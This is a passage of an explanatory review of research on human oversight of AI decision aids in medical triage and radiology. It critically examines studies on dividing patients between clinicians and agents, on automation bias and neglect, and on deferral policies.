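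Even so, everyone said yes when the experimenter asked whether the explanations were important, and one person said it would have been "very unpleasant" to work without them. An explanation can only help a clinician catch a wrong decision if she reads it in time, so these answers are weak evidence that the explanations supported oversight. Participants may have found it reassuring just to know that an explanation was there.

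Participants complained most about losing the overview. Five agreed that it was difficult to keep track of patients and beds, with four rating their agreement 4 out of 5 and one rating it 5. They felt they had to monitor everyone, including the agent's patients, because the agent's decisions limited their own. If the agent filled the last intensive care bed, a participant could no longer offer it to the next severely ill person. Three said they often could not keep adequate control while watching the agent and treating their own patients at the same time. The time model suggests that this problem would arise when clinicians and the agent share the same beds.

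Two people felt no such pressure with the same design. They had noticed that the agent followed the values they had given it and concluded that they could safely leave its patients alone, which gave them more time for their own patients. Their workload fell because they stopped monitoring, so their relief is not evidence that monitoring had become easier.

All the participants valued being able to overrule the agent's allocation and said it made them feel more in control. Van der Waa and colleagues do not report how often anyone did so. Duke Health's *Comment* describes four conditions for meaningful oversight of medical AI: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. In the divided round, participants had the authority and a way to take patients back from the agent, but most seem to have been short of time, which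 makes the other three conditions much less useful.

Participants also answered a questionnaire item on whether they felt responsible for the patients' well-being. The average was 4.16 out of 5 in the divided round and 4.58 in the advice round. Both are high, so the drop alone does not mean that people stopped caring about the agent's patients. The interviews give more support for this worry, because the researchers concluded that participants felt responsible only for their own decisions, not for the whole team's.

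### The advice and autonomous designs

Participants found the advice round strenuous but felt they had adequate control. They liked that the agent supplied the survival figures and left the decision to them. Five of them missed having these figures in the divided round.

Advice that matched a participant's first opinion felt like confirmation. When it differed, many took this as a sign to change their decision. They seem to have thought of the agent as a stand-in for the medical profession. "All those other doctors probably know best," one person said, and another felt they could ignore the explanations for the same reason. The recommendations came from ten laypeople who had not faced a shortage of beds.

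Everyone was uncomfortable in the autonomous round. Two people blamed the pace and two blamed their inability to overrule the agent. One said that reading a single explanation meant missing the decisions on three other patients. Four were not motivated to supervise at all. The only control the autonomous design offers is the questionnaire that elicits participants' values beforehand, and nobody felt that answering it had given them control, including people who agreed that the agent followed their answers. The agent may well have been responding to their reasons, as the theory of meaningful human control requires, without making them feel in control.

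Van der Waa and colleagues are not fully consistent about which design the seven health professionals preferred. At one point they write that all seven preferred the advice design. Elsewhere they write that three preferred it, two wanted a combination of advice and division, and five ranked advice first. These later figures are consistent if the two who wanted a combination ranked advice first. But all seven can't have preferred advice, because one favoured the autonomous design, on condition that the human could overrule the agent. The other six liked the autonomous design least.

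Four people were interested in the divided design, especially once the agent was "more mature". They wanted an agent that would show them the survival figures and also decide some cases itself. The safest reading is therefore that five of the seven preferred advice, and that there was considerable interest in dividing patients later on. The one vote for autonomy is weaker evidence of support for full autonomy than it seems, because an autonomous agent that a clinician can overrule case by case is close to a divided design in which the agent starts with every patient.

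### How much weight the findings can bear

One of the seven participants missed the divided round because of technical problems, yet the counts for that round add up to seven, with five people who struggled to keep an overview and "the other two" who did not. The average for responsibility does fit six people, since six whole-number answers totalling 25 give 4.17, or 4.16 if truncated. The closest averages seven answers can give are 4.14 and 4.29.

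So at least one person in the reported split cannot have done the round as described. The true split could be five to one or four to two, and a majority had trouble either way. In another passage, the researchers write that all the experts had difficulty keeping track, which contradicts the account of the two who felt no pressure. The autonomous round has a similar problem. Five people who read the explanations supposedly rated them 3.67 on average for helping them understand cause and effect, but five whole-number ratings can average 3.6 or 3.8, not 3.67. The interviews still have some value, but these errors are a good reason not to rely on the exact counts.

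The fall in felt responsibility is also very small in absolute terms. In the advice round, four people answered 5 and three answered 4, for a total of 32 points. Without the person who missed the next round, the total is 27 or 28. The six answers in the divided round add up to 25. The fall is therefore two or three points across six people, and two or three of them each answering one point lower could account for it.

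The fixed order is a bigger problem for the claim about speed. Before the divided round, participants had already triaged 32 patients, learned the screen and read the guidelines, so they might have felt faster in a third round whatever the agent did. They also had fewer patients to decide and no longer had survival figures to look at, so the two rounds differed in several ways. The researchers report no decision times, so it is unknown whether the work was actually faster. Van den Bosch and colleagues later put the three designs in random order to remove the effect of a fixed order.

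Practice is a much less convincing explanation for the lost overview. Knowing the screen better should make it easier to keep track of patients and beds, so any effect of practice probably hid some of the difficulty. Tiredness could have made tracking harder, since the session was long. But participants said they had trouble because the agent was filling beds they needed, which tiredness does not explain. This makes the lost overview the study's most credible finding, despite the confusion over the count.

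The method may also have added to the time pressure. Participants had to describe what they were doing while patients were getting worse, and the experimenter prompted them to say why. Talking took time and attention that they could have used to read explanations, so a clinician working in silence might read more of them. The researchers also recruited people through their own networks and interviewed them face to face, which could have made the answers kinder. Participants may have called the explanations important partly out of politeness to the people who built them, but politeness is less likely to account for their complaints.

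Finally, the study cannot show whether any of the designs helped patients. The simulation kept a running count of recoveries and deaths, but the researchers do not report outcomes for each design, so it is unclear whether patients did well in the rounds where participants felt relieved.

### Overtrust or a sensible use of time?

Van der Waa and colleagues suspect that some participants trusted the agents too much and relied on them more than on their own judgement, although they were instructed to be critical. They suggest that automation bias may be why participants did not make time for the explanations. They also note that the explanations were supposed to prevent overtrust, but a person who already trusts the agent too much has no reason to read them.

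The advice round gives this reading some support. Participants changed their minds when the agent disagreed with them, and they credited it with medical experience it did not have. Other researchers have also found that AI can influence clinicians' judgments. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians estimated the survival chances of 59 critically ill patients from their records, then saw an AI system's estimate. According to LISAvienna, the physicians' estimates shifted by about 30 percent on average.

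*Just Following AI Orders* tested how biased advice affected clinicians and non-experts deciding whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Without advice, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased algorithm told them what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Their decisions remained unbiased when the algorithm only flagged something about the case and left the choice to them. In *Resilience Towards Bias in Artificial Agents*, a thesis on human-agent triage, Stigchel (2021) also warns that people without meaningful control may fail to detect an agent's bias.

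But these studies are about advice, and leaving a patient with an agent is a different decision. In the divided round it was often a reasonable one. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to read an explanation while four people are waiting. Each explanation then adds a minute of waiting in total, spread over four patients. If one explanation in twenty reveals a mistake, finding that mistake costs 20 patient-minutes. That might be worthwhile if the mistake would deprive somebody of a bed they badly need. It probably isn't if the patient would recover on the ward anyway and the people in the queue are getting worse. (These numbers are invented, since the study did not measure reading times or mistakes.)

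The scoring rule also limited how badly the agent could go wrong. The four priorities can move a score by at most one point, so while beds are available the agent never sends a patient with severe symptoms home or one with mild symptoms to intensive care. A participant who had watched it for a while could reasonably conclude that its decisions were never far out of line with the symptoms. The person who left patients with the agent to get them treated sooner had considered the delay, which is hard to call a bias.

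Across the designs, participants most often asked for an explanation when the agent disagreed with their own first impression. This is a good way to use limited time, but it works only for patients they have already looked at. Someone who doesn't open the files of the agent's patients has no first impression to compare, and will miss mistakes that a glance would have revealed.

In the divided design, time pressure seems to explain better than overtrust why people skipped explanations. They gave this reason themselves, and it doesn't assume they misjudged the agent. Overtrust is more plausible in the advice round, where they had to open every file anyway and still gave up their own opinions. The two people who felt relieved in the divided round are harder to classify. They had some evidence that the agent followed their stated values, but an agent can follow someone's answers to four questions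 and still make poor triage decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues also later found that participants' stated values did not predict their own decisions.

The study can't show whether lack of time or too much trust keeps people from checking the agent's decisions, because the researchers did not plant wrong decisions among the agent's patients. An experiment could plant them and vary how fast patients arrive. If people catch many more of the mistakes when they have time, then time is the main obstacle. If they still don't check, they probably trust the agent too much. A hospital could address a lack of time by adding staff or shortening the explanations, but neither would do much about excessive trust.

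### Agents that adjust to the clinician's workload

Van der Waa and colleagues draw two design aims from the interviews. The first is to make people feel responsible for what the agent does, because otherwise they lack the motivation to control it. The second is to keep people who do feel responsible from intervening more than necessary, because participants wanted to make as many decisions as possible even when they were already busy.

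To reconcile the two, the researchers propose agents that estimate the human's mental state and adjust how they work with that person. An agent might base its estimate on physiological measurements or on the person not having responded for a certain time. It could then change the division of work, shorten its explanations or save them for a quieter moment. It would also track how much the person relies on it, and encourage a clinician under pressure to stay involved. The researchers did not test these proposals in the study. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026), a later paper from the same Dutch research institute, TNO, derives guidelines for planning such teamwork around the way human performance changes over time.

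The interviews suggest why this would be difficult. Some participants were overwhelmed and could not keep up, while others were content to leave the agent alone. A participant in either group might not touch any of the agent's patients for five minutes. A threshold based on missing responses would not distinguish between them, although the overwhelmed participant needs fewer demands on her attention and the contented one may need a reason to check the agent's patients. Physiological signals might tell them apart, but they would not show whether the relaxed participant was right to be relaxed.

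Adjusting the workload probably would not restore the overview either. If the agent takes more patients when the clinician is busy, it makes more of the decisions that fill the beds, and she has more to catch up on afterwards. A simpler remedy for this complaint might be to tell her before the agent uses one of the last beds, and to hold the bed for a few seconds so that she can object. Participants themselves made similarly modest requests, asking for the survival figures back and less text to read.

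The researchers also propose a way to improve delayed control, which participants hardly experienced as control. When a clinician changes the agent's instructions, the agent could simulate the consequences and show them to her. In the example above, she would learn that favouring younger people, medical staff and parents sends a severely ill man of 71 to the ward while a less sick nurse gets an intensive care bed. She could then change her answers before the shift, while she has time to think and no patients are waiting.

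## Controlled experiments that compare ways of dividing decisions

The interviews did not show whether any of the three designs led to better triage. In February 2021, three months later, the Dutch group ran a controlled experiment on a similar simulated ward, which Van den Bosch and colleagues published in 2025. To keep the group uniform, the researchers excluded anyone who studied or worked in medicine, so none of the 21 participants had medical training. Each participant triaged 16 patients alone and then another 16 under each design, with the three designs in random order. They had three intensive care beds and six ward beds to assign, and could send any number of patients home.

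The main aim was to test ways of measuring meaningful human control, and comparing the designs came second.

### Three measures of control

Subjective control is how much participants felt in charge. After each round, they rated four statements about whether it was hard to keep an overview, whether they felt time pressure, whether their decisions had been appropriate at the time, and whether care was well distributed. They also reviewed four randomly chosen patients and said how content they were with each decision.

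Normative control is the ability to make the team follow official guidelines. To score it, the researchers asked an ambulance nurse with more than 20 years' experience to mark which of the three destinations complied with the guidelines for each of the 64 patient cards. He judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. A team's score is the share of its decisions that he had marked as compliant. The researchers call this a weak measure because a team can follow the guidelines by luck.

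Moral control is the ability to make the team act on one's own values. After the solo round, participants stated their priorities on age, gender, family situation and profession, much as in 2021. If someone favoured married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scored +1, to the ward 0 and home −1. The researchers averaged these scores over the 16 decisions in a round.

### Changes to the divided design

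Participants, not the agent, now sorted the patients, though the agent could hand some of its own back. If a shortage of beds forced it to give a patient less care than its rule called for, it alerted the participant, who could take over. If it held several patients whose scores were within half a point of each other, it returned them all. In the study by van der Waa and colleagues, the agent had returned only patients who tied exactly for a single bed.

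Half a point is a wide margin in this scoring system. Symptoms contribute 1, 2 or 3 points, as before, and the agent adds the average of five ratings, each between −1 and +1, for fitness, age, profession, gender and family situation. Because the agent averages the ratings, two equally sick patients will often score within half a point of each other. An agent that followed the rule literally would return most such pairs, whether or not beds were scarce.

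The researchers do not report how many patients' cases the agent decided. If it decided only a few, the divided round was not very different from triaging alone, and its results are weak evidence of what happens when an agent takes half the caseload.

### Guideline compliance and survival

Only 54% of all decisions complied with the guidelines, which was almost inevitable because the researchers sent in more severely ill patients than the intensive care unit could hold. Compliance differed between conditions (F(3,60) = 18.79, p < 0.05) and was highest in the divided design. The number of patients who survived one simulated day also differed (F(3,18) = 33.7, p < 0.01) and was highest in the advice and divided designs.

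The table compares pairs of conditions. The t-value is the average difference relative to how much that difference varied between participants. With 21 participants, a value above about 2.09 is significant at the usual 5% level.

| Comparison | Guideline compliance | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Alone and advice | Advice higher, t = 3.15 | Advice higher, t = 7.1 |
| Alone and divided | Divided higher, t = 5.58 | Divided higher, t = 2.26 |
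| Alone and autonomous | No significant difference, t = 1.57 | No significant difference, t = 2.03 |
| Advice and divided | Divided higher, t = 3.31 | Advice apparently higher, t = 2.81 |
| Advice and autonomous | Advice higher, t = 2.76 | Advice higher, t = 8.60 |
| Divided and autonomous | Divided higher, t = 8.37 | Divided higher, t = 4.94 |

The ranking of the advice design above the divided design on survival is an inference. The published t-values have no sign, but the advice design differed much more from both the solo round and the autonomous design than the divided design did, which suggests that advice came first. This is also one of the less secure results. Each of the six comparisons could produce a false positive, and the strict Bonferroni correction for this would raise the t-value needed for significance to about 2.93. The divided design's lead on compliance would still be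 significant, but the advice design's lead on survival would not.

The two measures can rank the designs differently because the nurse judged patients one at a time, while survival depends on how the team uses its beds over the whole round. Suppose one intensive care bed is left, and a severely ill but fit man has a 95% chance of surviving in intensive care and 85% on the ward. A frailer woman who arrives ten minutes later has a 70% chance in intensive care and 20% on the ward. The nurse has marked only intensive care as compliant for him, but accepts either for her. If the man gets the bed, both decisions comply and 1.15 patients survive on average. If the participant saves the bed for the woman, only one decision complies, but 1.55 survive. (These numbers are invented.)

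Van den Bosch and colleagues write that many participants planned ahead like this, but later concede that the experiment can't show whether people did so or whether it worked. Planning ahead would have been easiest in the advice design, where the agent showed statistics from earlier patients and the participant decided where everyone went. In the divided design, the agent gave each of its patients the bed that matched their score if one was free, and never held a bed back.

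The autonomous design did badly on both measures, and the researchers attribute its lower compliance to participants having no influence on the decisions. The agent's cut-offs may have contributed as much. For example, if a participant stated no preferences, a severely ill 65-year-old of average fitness who does not work in healthcare would start with 3 points and lose a tenth of a point for age, leaving 2.9. The cut-off for intensive care is 3, so the agent would send this patient to the ward even if all three intensive care beds were empty. In the 2021 version the cut-off was 2.5. A person able to intervene could have corrected such decisions, but a lower cut-off might have made this unnecessary.

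A larger problem for all the comparisons of compliance and survival is that the researchers used a different series of 16 patients for each of the four conditions. Every participant therefore saw one set of patients in the divided round and another in the advice round. The researchers describe the series as similar, but each decision in a round of 16 is worth more than six percentage points of compliance, so a few cards on which the nurse accepted two destinations instead of one could raise a design's score. Randomising the order of the designs does not remove this problem. Rotating the patient series between designs as well would have made the experiment much stronger. The solo round also always came first, so practice may account for part of any improvement over it.

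### Felt control, moral load and what the study left out

Participants did not feel significantly more in control under one design than another, according to a Friedman test, which ranks each person's answers across conditions (χ²(3, N = 19) = 6.17). Their contentment with individual decisions did not differ significantly either (χ²(3, N = 21) = 3.74). With so few people, these results don't establish that the designs felt the same. One of the statements was also ambiguous, because a participant who agreed that "my decisions" had distributed care well may have meant only their own patients, or may have approved of the outcome without feeling any control over it.

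Moral load did differ between conditions (χ²(3, N = 19) = 9.44, p < 0.05). To measure it, participants rated how far they felt responsible for the patients, faced choices that the guidelines did not settle, made choices they would be reluctant to make in real life, and felt uncomfortable about those choices. Moral load was lower in the autonomous design than in each of the other conditions, which did not differ from one another. Dividing the patients therefore did not detectably reduce moral load compared with working alone (Z = −0.46) or with advice (Z = −0.77).

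The hand-back rule may explain this. Even if the agent decided many routine cases, it returned the patients who were hardest to choose between, so participants still faced the dilemmas. The lower load in the autonomous design isn't clearly an improvement, because feeling responsible for the patients counts towards the load, and people who had stopped caring what happened would also have scored low. Participants liked the autonomous design least and found it the least believable, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved in it.

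The measure of moral control failed, with average scores that ranged from −0.22 in the divided design to 0.12 in the advice design and did not differ from zero overall. Van den Bosch and colleagues blame their questions, which were too blunt to make people think hard about their values, and suggest using dialogue or immersive scenarios instead. The scoring is also flawed. If a participant favours married people, sending home a married patient with mild symptoms counts as a decision against the participant's values, even though it is the right decision. In the autonomous design, the agent's rule included each participant's stated preferences, so a working measure should have given a positive score, but the average was −0.14. The result therefore doesn't show whether people ignored their stated values or the score failed to detect them.

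The researchers did not measure decision time, trust or monitoring effort. The experiment therefore cannot confirm that dividing the patients made the work faster, as the health professionals in the interviews believed, or that watching the agent's share overloaded people. The closest evidence is that participants said they had a relatively good overview and did not feel too much time pressure, whereas most of the interviewed professionals had struggled to keep track of patients and beds.

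This difference has several possible explanations. Participants chose which patients to hand over, so they may have known more about them than the professionals did about patients the agent had picked. Participants may also have paid less attention to the agent's patients, or lacked the experience to notice what they were missing. The researchers tested the four statements only as a combined score, so it is unclear whether people found it harder to keep an overview in the divided round than in the others. The experimenter also noted that many participants found the task difficult and some worried whether they had done the right thing, which does not fit well with their calm ratings.

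### An agent with a deliberate bias

The agents in that experiment were meant to be helpful. In a related experiment, *Intelligent decision support in medical triage*, van der Stigchel, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would correct for an agent's biased advice, so that the team's decisions were still fair. Participants triaged pandemic patients with an agent that supplied extra information and advice. One version of the agent gave sound advice and the other gave biased advice.

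The data suggested that they did not, although the researchers call the study exploratory. In an earlier thesis, apparently about the same experiment, Stigchel writes that the agents gave no explanations, so participants may have had little information beyond the advice and the patient's file.

Bias is particularly hard to correct one patient at a time. Suppose an agent recommends too little care for one in three women. In a round of 16 patients, half of them women, that affects two or three people, whose age, fitness or symptoms could explain the recommendation. A participant could review every patient carefully and still not see the pattern. An analyst with a thousand past recommendations would find it easily. Hospitals therefore have reason to check their records for bias as well as relying on the doctor on duty.

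The experiment tested only the advice design, in which the participant decides for every patient. In a divided design, the doctor would see fewer of the agent's decisions and might be even less likely to notice a bias. Medical training may not help much, since the clinicians in *Just Following AI Orders* also followed biased recommendations.

### Letting moral sensitivity decide who decides

The triage agent recognised a dilemma by comparing patients' scores. In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tried a more general method in a firefighting simulation. They worked with the Rotterdam Fire Brigade, which uses a firefighting robot. In the simulation, a participant and an agent searched a burning building of 14 offices for victims. They faced four kinds of decision, including whether to send in firefighters to rescue a critically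 injured person and whether to put out a fire before evacuating someone with mild injuries.

To build the agents, the researchers asked firefighters which features of a situation mattered most, such as the temperature, the number of victims or how fast smoke was spreading. Then 54 people rated the moral sensitivity of various situations on a seven-point scale. The researchers used the resulting 1,153 data points to fit a formula for each kind of decision, which predicts moral sensitivity from the features. During the task, the agent kept decisions with low predicted sensitivity and passed the more sensitive ones to the participant, who could also take decisions back from it.

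Seventy-two people each worked with two agents, one of which assigned more of the decisions to itself. The researchers also divided participants into three groups. When an agent allocated a decision, one group got no additional information, another saw how much each feature had contributed, and the third saw the decision's potential consequences.

People had more moral trust in the less autonomous agent, agreed more with its allocations, and had more meaningful human control over it. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer being involved to having a more autonomous agent. That may be true, but participants in this experiment supervised only one agent and had no other patients getting sicker while they made its decisions. A doctor might prefer the more autonomous agent once nine people are waiting, even if she trusts its morals less. It is also easier to trust an agent that leaves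 the most sensitive decisions to someone else.

The explanations also affected what people did. Participants who saw potential consequences disagreed with the agents more and took back more decisions, especially in morally sensitive situations. In the triage interviews, however, health professionals skipped explanations because reading them took too long. A short statement of what could happen to a patient might therefore be more useful to a busy doctor than an account of how the agent calculated its score.

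More intervention isn't necessarily better oversight. Verhagen and colleagues interpret the increase as people taking on greater moral responsibility, but a vivid description of possible harm could also lead someone to take over a decision that the agent would have made well. On a ward, taking over would use the doctor's time, so a hospital would want to know how often it improved the outcome. That is hard to establish for moral decisions, because people may disagree about which outcome is better.

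Both experiments also leave open whose judgement the allocation should follow. The firefighting formula reflects the ratings of the 54 people in the survey. Someone who finds a situation more troubling than those respondents did may never receive the decision, unless she notices that the agent has kept it. The triage rule has a similar weakness because it treats two patients as a dilemma when their scores are close, whether or not the doctor finds the choice hard.

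### Will people accept the division that works best?

Even if researchers knew which division of patients gives the best results, the people in charge might not choose it. In *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026) asked 200 people to play a manager who assigns projects to an AI system or a human worker. For each project, the manager knew how accurate the AI and the worker were likely to be, and how much the worker would enjoy the project compared with the alternative task.

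If managers cared only about results, they would always choose whichever was more accurate. Instead, participants gave up some accuracy for the worker's sake. The researchers modelled the choices as

Pr(assign to human) = σ(b₀ + b₁(x_h − x_AI) + b₂·ρ)

where x_h and x_AI are the accuracy of the human and the AI system in percent, ρ is the worker's relative enjoyment, with a maximum of 100 points, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The ratio b₁/b₂ is an exchange rate, the number of enjoyment points that make up for one percentage point of accuracy. It came out at 3.46, so if the AI system was ten points more accurate, the worker had to enjoy the project by about 35 points more for the manager to be equally willing to choose either. People gave more weight to sparing the worker a disliked task (a rate of 3.01) than to providing an enjoyable one (4.05).

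A second experiment with 600 people varied the stakes. The exchange rate rose from 2.96 for low stakes to 4.03 for medium and 6.11 for high stakes. Participants cared more about accuracy when the stakes were higher, but they still cared about enjoyment. By rough arithmetic, the maximum enjoyment could make up for an accuracy gap of about 34 points at low stakes, but only about 16 at high stakes.

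The researchers gave the same choices to 21 large language models, which might one day allocate such work. Most of the models reacted much more strongly to the stakes than people did, and five never gave up any accuracy for enjoyment when the stakes were high. A hospital that let a language model divide its patients could therefore get a different division from the one its managers would choose.

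Participants were choosing for somebody else, and the choices concerned imaginary projects rather than patients. A doctor who would do the work herself might give her own enjoyment more weight, or feel that enjoyment should not count at all when someone's life is at stake. Participants also knew both accuracy figures exactly, which a hospital rarely would, and did not have to consider the time spent checking the AI system's work.

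Still, enjoyment could matter in medicine because the differences in accuracy are often small. Collins and colleagues point out that AI systems may take over tasks people like and leave them with less pleasant ones, such as checking the system's output. In the retinal images that Raghu and colleagues studied, the algorithm's error rate was about 1.5 percentage points lower than the doctors'. At the high-stakes exchange rate, about nine points of enjoyment would offset that difference, if the rate holds for such small gaps. A manager might accept the higher error rate to keep doctors interested in their work, but it would mean about 150 more errors per 10,000 images.

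## Reading experiments that compare AI advice with separate caseloads

The Dutch simulations had few participants, and no test could settle which triage decisions were right. Radiology allows larger and stricter comparisons between giving clinicians AI advice and dividing patients between clinicians and AI, because researchers can show many professionals the same old images and check their answers against a reference diagnosis. One such experiment suggests that radiologists gain little from seeing an AI system's prediction for every patient, and that the AI should decide some cases alone while radiologists read the rest without it.

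### 227 radiologists and an AI system for chest X-rays

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first released in 2023 and last revised in August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients of Stanford's hospitals. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals. They always saw the chest X-ray, but the researchers varied whether they also saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). For each possible finding, the radiologist moved a slider to show how probable it was, then said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

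The experiment had three parts. In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each of the four conditions. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repetitions so that they would forget their earlier answers. In the third, the other 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The last two parts show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes when the radiologist sees the AI's prediction.

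Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five chest specialists at another hospital read every X-ray alongside the patient's clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. The experiment therefore measured accuracy as agreement with these specialists.

The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays. It used only the image but was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it would rate the patient with the condition as more likely to have it about 85% of the time. The researchers calculated that ideally combining its prediction with the radiologist's own reading would raise this to 88%.

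The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the gap between their answers and the AI's by 18.3%, but did not significantly improve their average accuracy. The clinical history, which the AI never had, brought their answers 4.0% closer to the panel's, a change of less than one percentage point on the probability scale.

The AI's predictions also slowed radiologists down. Radiologists spent an average of 2.79 minutes on each patient, and the predictions added about 4%, or roughly seven seconds.

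The average effect was flat because the AI's predictions helped in some cases and did harm in others. They helped when they gave a condition a very low probability, and did harm when they fell in the middle of the scale. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI. A later analysis of the same data found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which radiologists would improve, so a hospital could not simply offer the AI to those who would benefit.

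The AI's lead over the typical radiologist depends on using the panel as the reference. Measured against the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% or 48% of radiologists, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. The pattern of help and harm persisted with this and several other references, so it is a more reliable finding than the 78%.

### Two errors in using a prediction

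Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how radiologists change their minds. It works with odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

ln(reported odds) = b × ln(AI factor) + d × ln(own odds)

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the radiologist's odds. A perfect reasoner would give the AI's evidence and their own reading a weight of 1 each (b = d = 1). The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own reading. Their first error was to give the AI's evidence much too little weight. The researchers call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias.

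Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI has detected something she missed, and its prediction should multiply her odds by eight, raising them to 2 to 1, or 67%. With the estimated weights, she would say about 34%. She has raised her estimate too little and may not order the treatment.

Underweighting alone cannot explain why predictions sometimes did harm, because someone who adjusts too little toward the AI's prediction still ends up closer to the right answer than before. The second error is treating the prediction as independent of one's own reading, although both come from the same X-ray.

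Suppose 15% of patients have the condition. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates 30%, and the AI also gives 30%. The AI's figure is twice the usual rate, so it looks like further evidence of disease. If the AI based its estimate on something else, she could reasonably go up to 51%. If it used the same shadow, she should stay at 30% because she has already counted that evidence. With the estimated weights, she would say about 37%. The mistake is worse if the AI usually gives 60% to patients with a shadow like this one. Its 30% is then reassuring and should lower her estimate, but she raises it.

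The patients in these examples are invented, but the radiologists did behave this way. When the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, when correct reasoning would have lowered them. According to the model, the second error led radiologists to adjust their estimates in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In these assessments, accuracy fell when radiologists saw the AI's prediction. Accuracy rose in the 25.1% of assessments where the model predicted a clear benefit and fell slightly in the remaining half, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

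The exact weights are somewhat tentative, because the researchers had to infer from each radiologist's reported probabilities what she had seen in the image, and they did not preregister this part of the analysis. But a simpler model without the second error fitted the data much worse.

### From two errors to separate caseloads

The argument for dividing the cases relies on actual mistakes, not on that model. For each level of the AI's prediction, the researchers compared the mistakes made by radiologists alone, radiologists with AI and the AI alone. They counted a false alarm as half as bad as a missed diagnosis, which matches the median radiologist's choices about follow-up. They then put a dollar value on a missed diagnosis, added $10 whenever a radiologist read the case, and chose the cheapest option. This method resembles computer scientists' deferral rules, except that the case can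 also go to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

If a missed diagnosis costs $1,000, paying a radiologist $10 per patient is worthwhile only where she prevents at least one miss, or two false alarms, per hundred patients. If a miss costs $100, she would have to prevent ten per hundred, which is close to all the mistakes there are, so the AI decides almost every case. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists take more cases, up to 51% for airspace opacity, the condition the study focuses on. They read most of those cases without the AI's prediction.

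When the AI is confident that a condition is absent, its prediction helps radiologists, but the AI does better still on its own. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better without its prediction. Radiologists who reasoned perfectly would never do worse for having more information, so the best policy would be to give them the uncertain cases along with the AI's predictions. The recommendation to separate the caseloads therefore depends on radiologists' errors in using the predictions being hard to correct. Participants had studied 50 examples of the AI's output but did not learn whether their own answers were right, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether months of practice with feedback would reduce these errors.

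The calculation also covers only one condition at a time, whereas a hospital assigns whole patients. This saves the radiologist time only if the AI can decide every relevant condition on the X-ray. If its prediction is clear for airspace opacity but uncertain for an enlarged heart, she still has to open the image. The more conditions that matter, the fewer patients the AI can handle alone.

A third assumption, which the CoDoC estimates share, is that nobody checks the AI's cases. With 51% of cases going to radiologists, the policy saves $4.90 per patient compared with a radiologist reading everything. By rough arithmetic, a one-minute check of each of the AI's cases would cost about $1.76 per patient, more than a third of the saving. Checking would also bring back the problem that the division was meant to avoid, because a radiologist who checks the AI's answer against the image is doing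 assisted reading.

### Assisted clinicians compared with both alternatives

Most studies of medical AI test whether clinicians do better with it than without it. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, September 2026) also tests whether clinicians with AI do better than the AI alone. It reports on 8,723 clinical reads in six settings, where each read is one clinician's judgment of one case. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than those without it but worse than the AI alone.

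Each answer's score is the Brier reward, 1 − (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A clinician who says 30% for a healthy patient scores 0.91, and one who says 27% scores about 0.93. The table gives the average differences in this reward, with standard errors in brackets.

| Setting | Reads | Assisted clinician minus clinician alone | Assisted clinician minus AI alone |
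|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, repeated after two weeks, no history | 1,980 | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) |
| Chest X-ray, repeated after two weeks, with history | 1,977 | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) |
| Chest X-ray, AI always second, no history | 875 | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) |
| Chest X-ray, AI always second, with history | 875 | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) |
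| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) |
| Melanoma, AI support with explanations | 1,508 | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) |

The six out of six result is weaker evidence than it sounds because the data come from only two studies. The four X-ray settings match the second and third parts of the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, down to the number of reads, so they do not independently confirm it. In the two X-ray settings with clinical history, the gain over the unassisted clinician is small enough that it could be due to chance. The AI therefore clearly helped radiologists only when they lacked the clinical history they would normally have. The melanoma gains are much larger, which suggests that the value of advice varies a lot between tasks.

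An AI that outperforms clinicians on average can still do worse on some patients, so its better average does not justify handing cases over to it. This happened with the retinal images that Raghu and colleagues studied, and in the X-ray data the AI did worse on patients for whom its predictions were uncertain. The reanalysis compares the assisted clinician with an AI that decides every case, so it does not test a division in which each side takes the cases it handles better.

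An AI could outscore dermatologists without improving anyone's care, because the score depends on how accurate their probabilities are, not on the decisions that follow. If a patient has melanoma, a dermatologist who says 60% scores 0.84 and an AI that says 95% scores almost 1, but both answers could lead to the same biopsy. The score also treats misses and false alarms alike, although a missed melanoma is usually much worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

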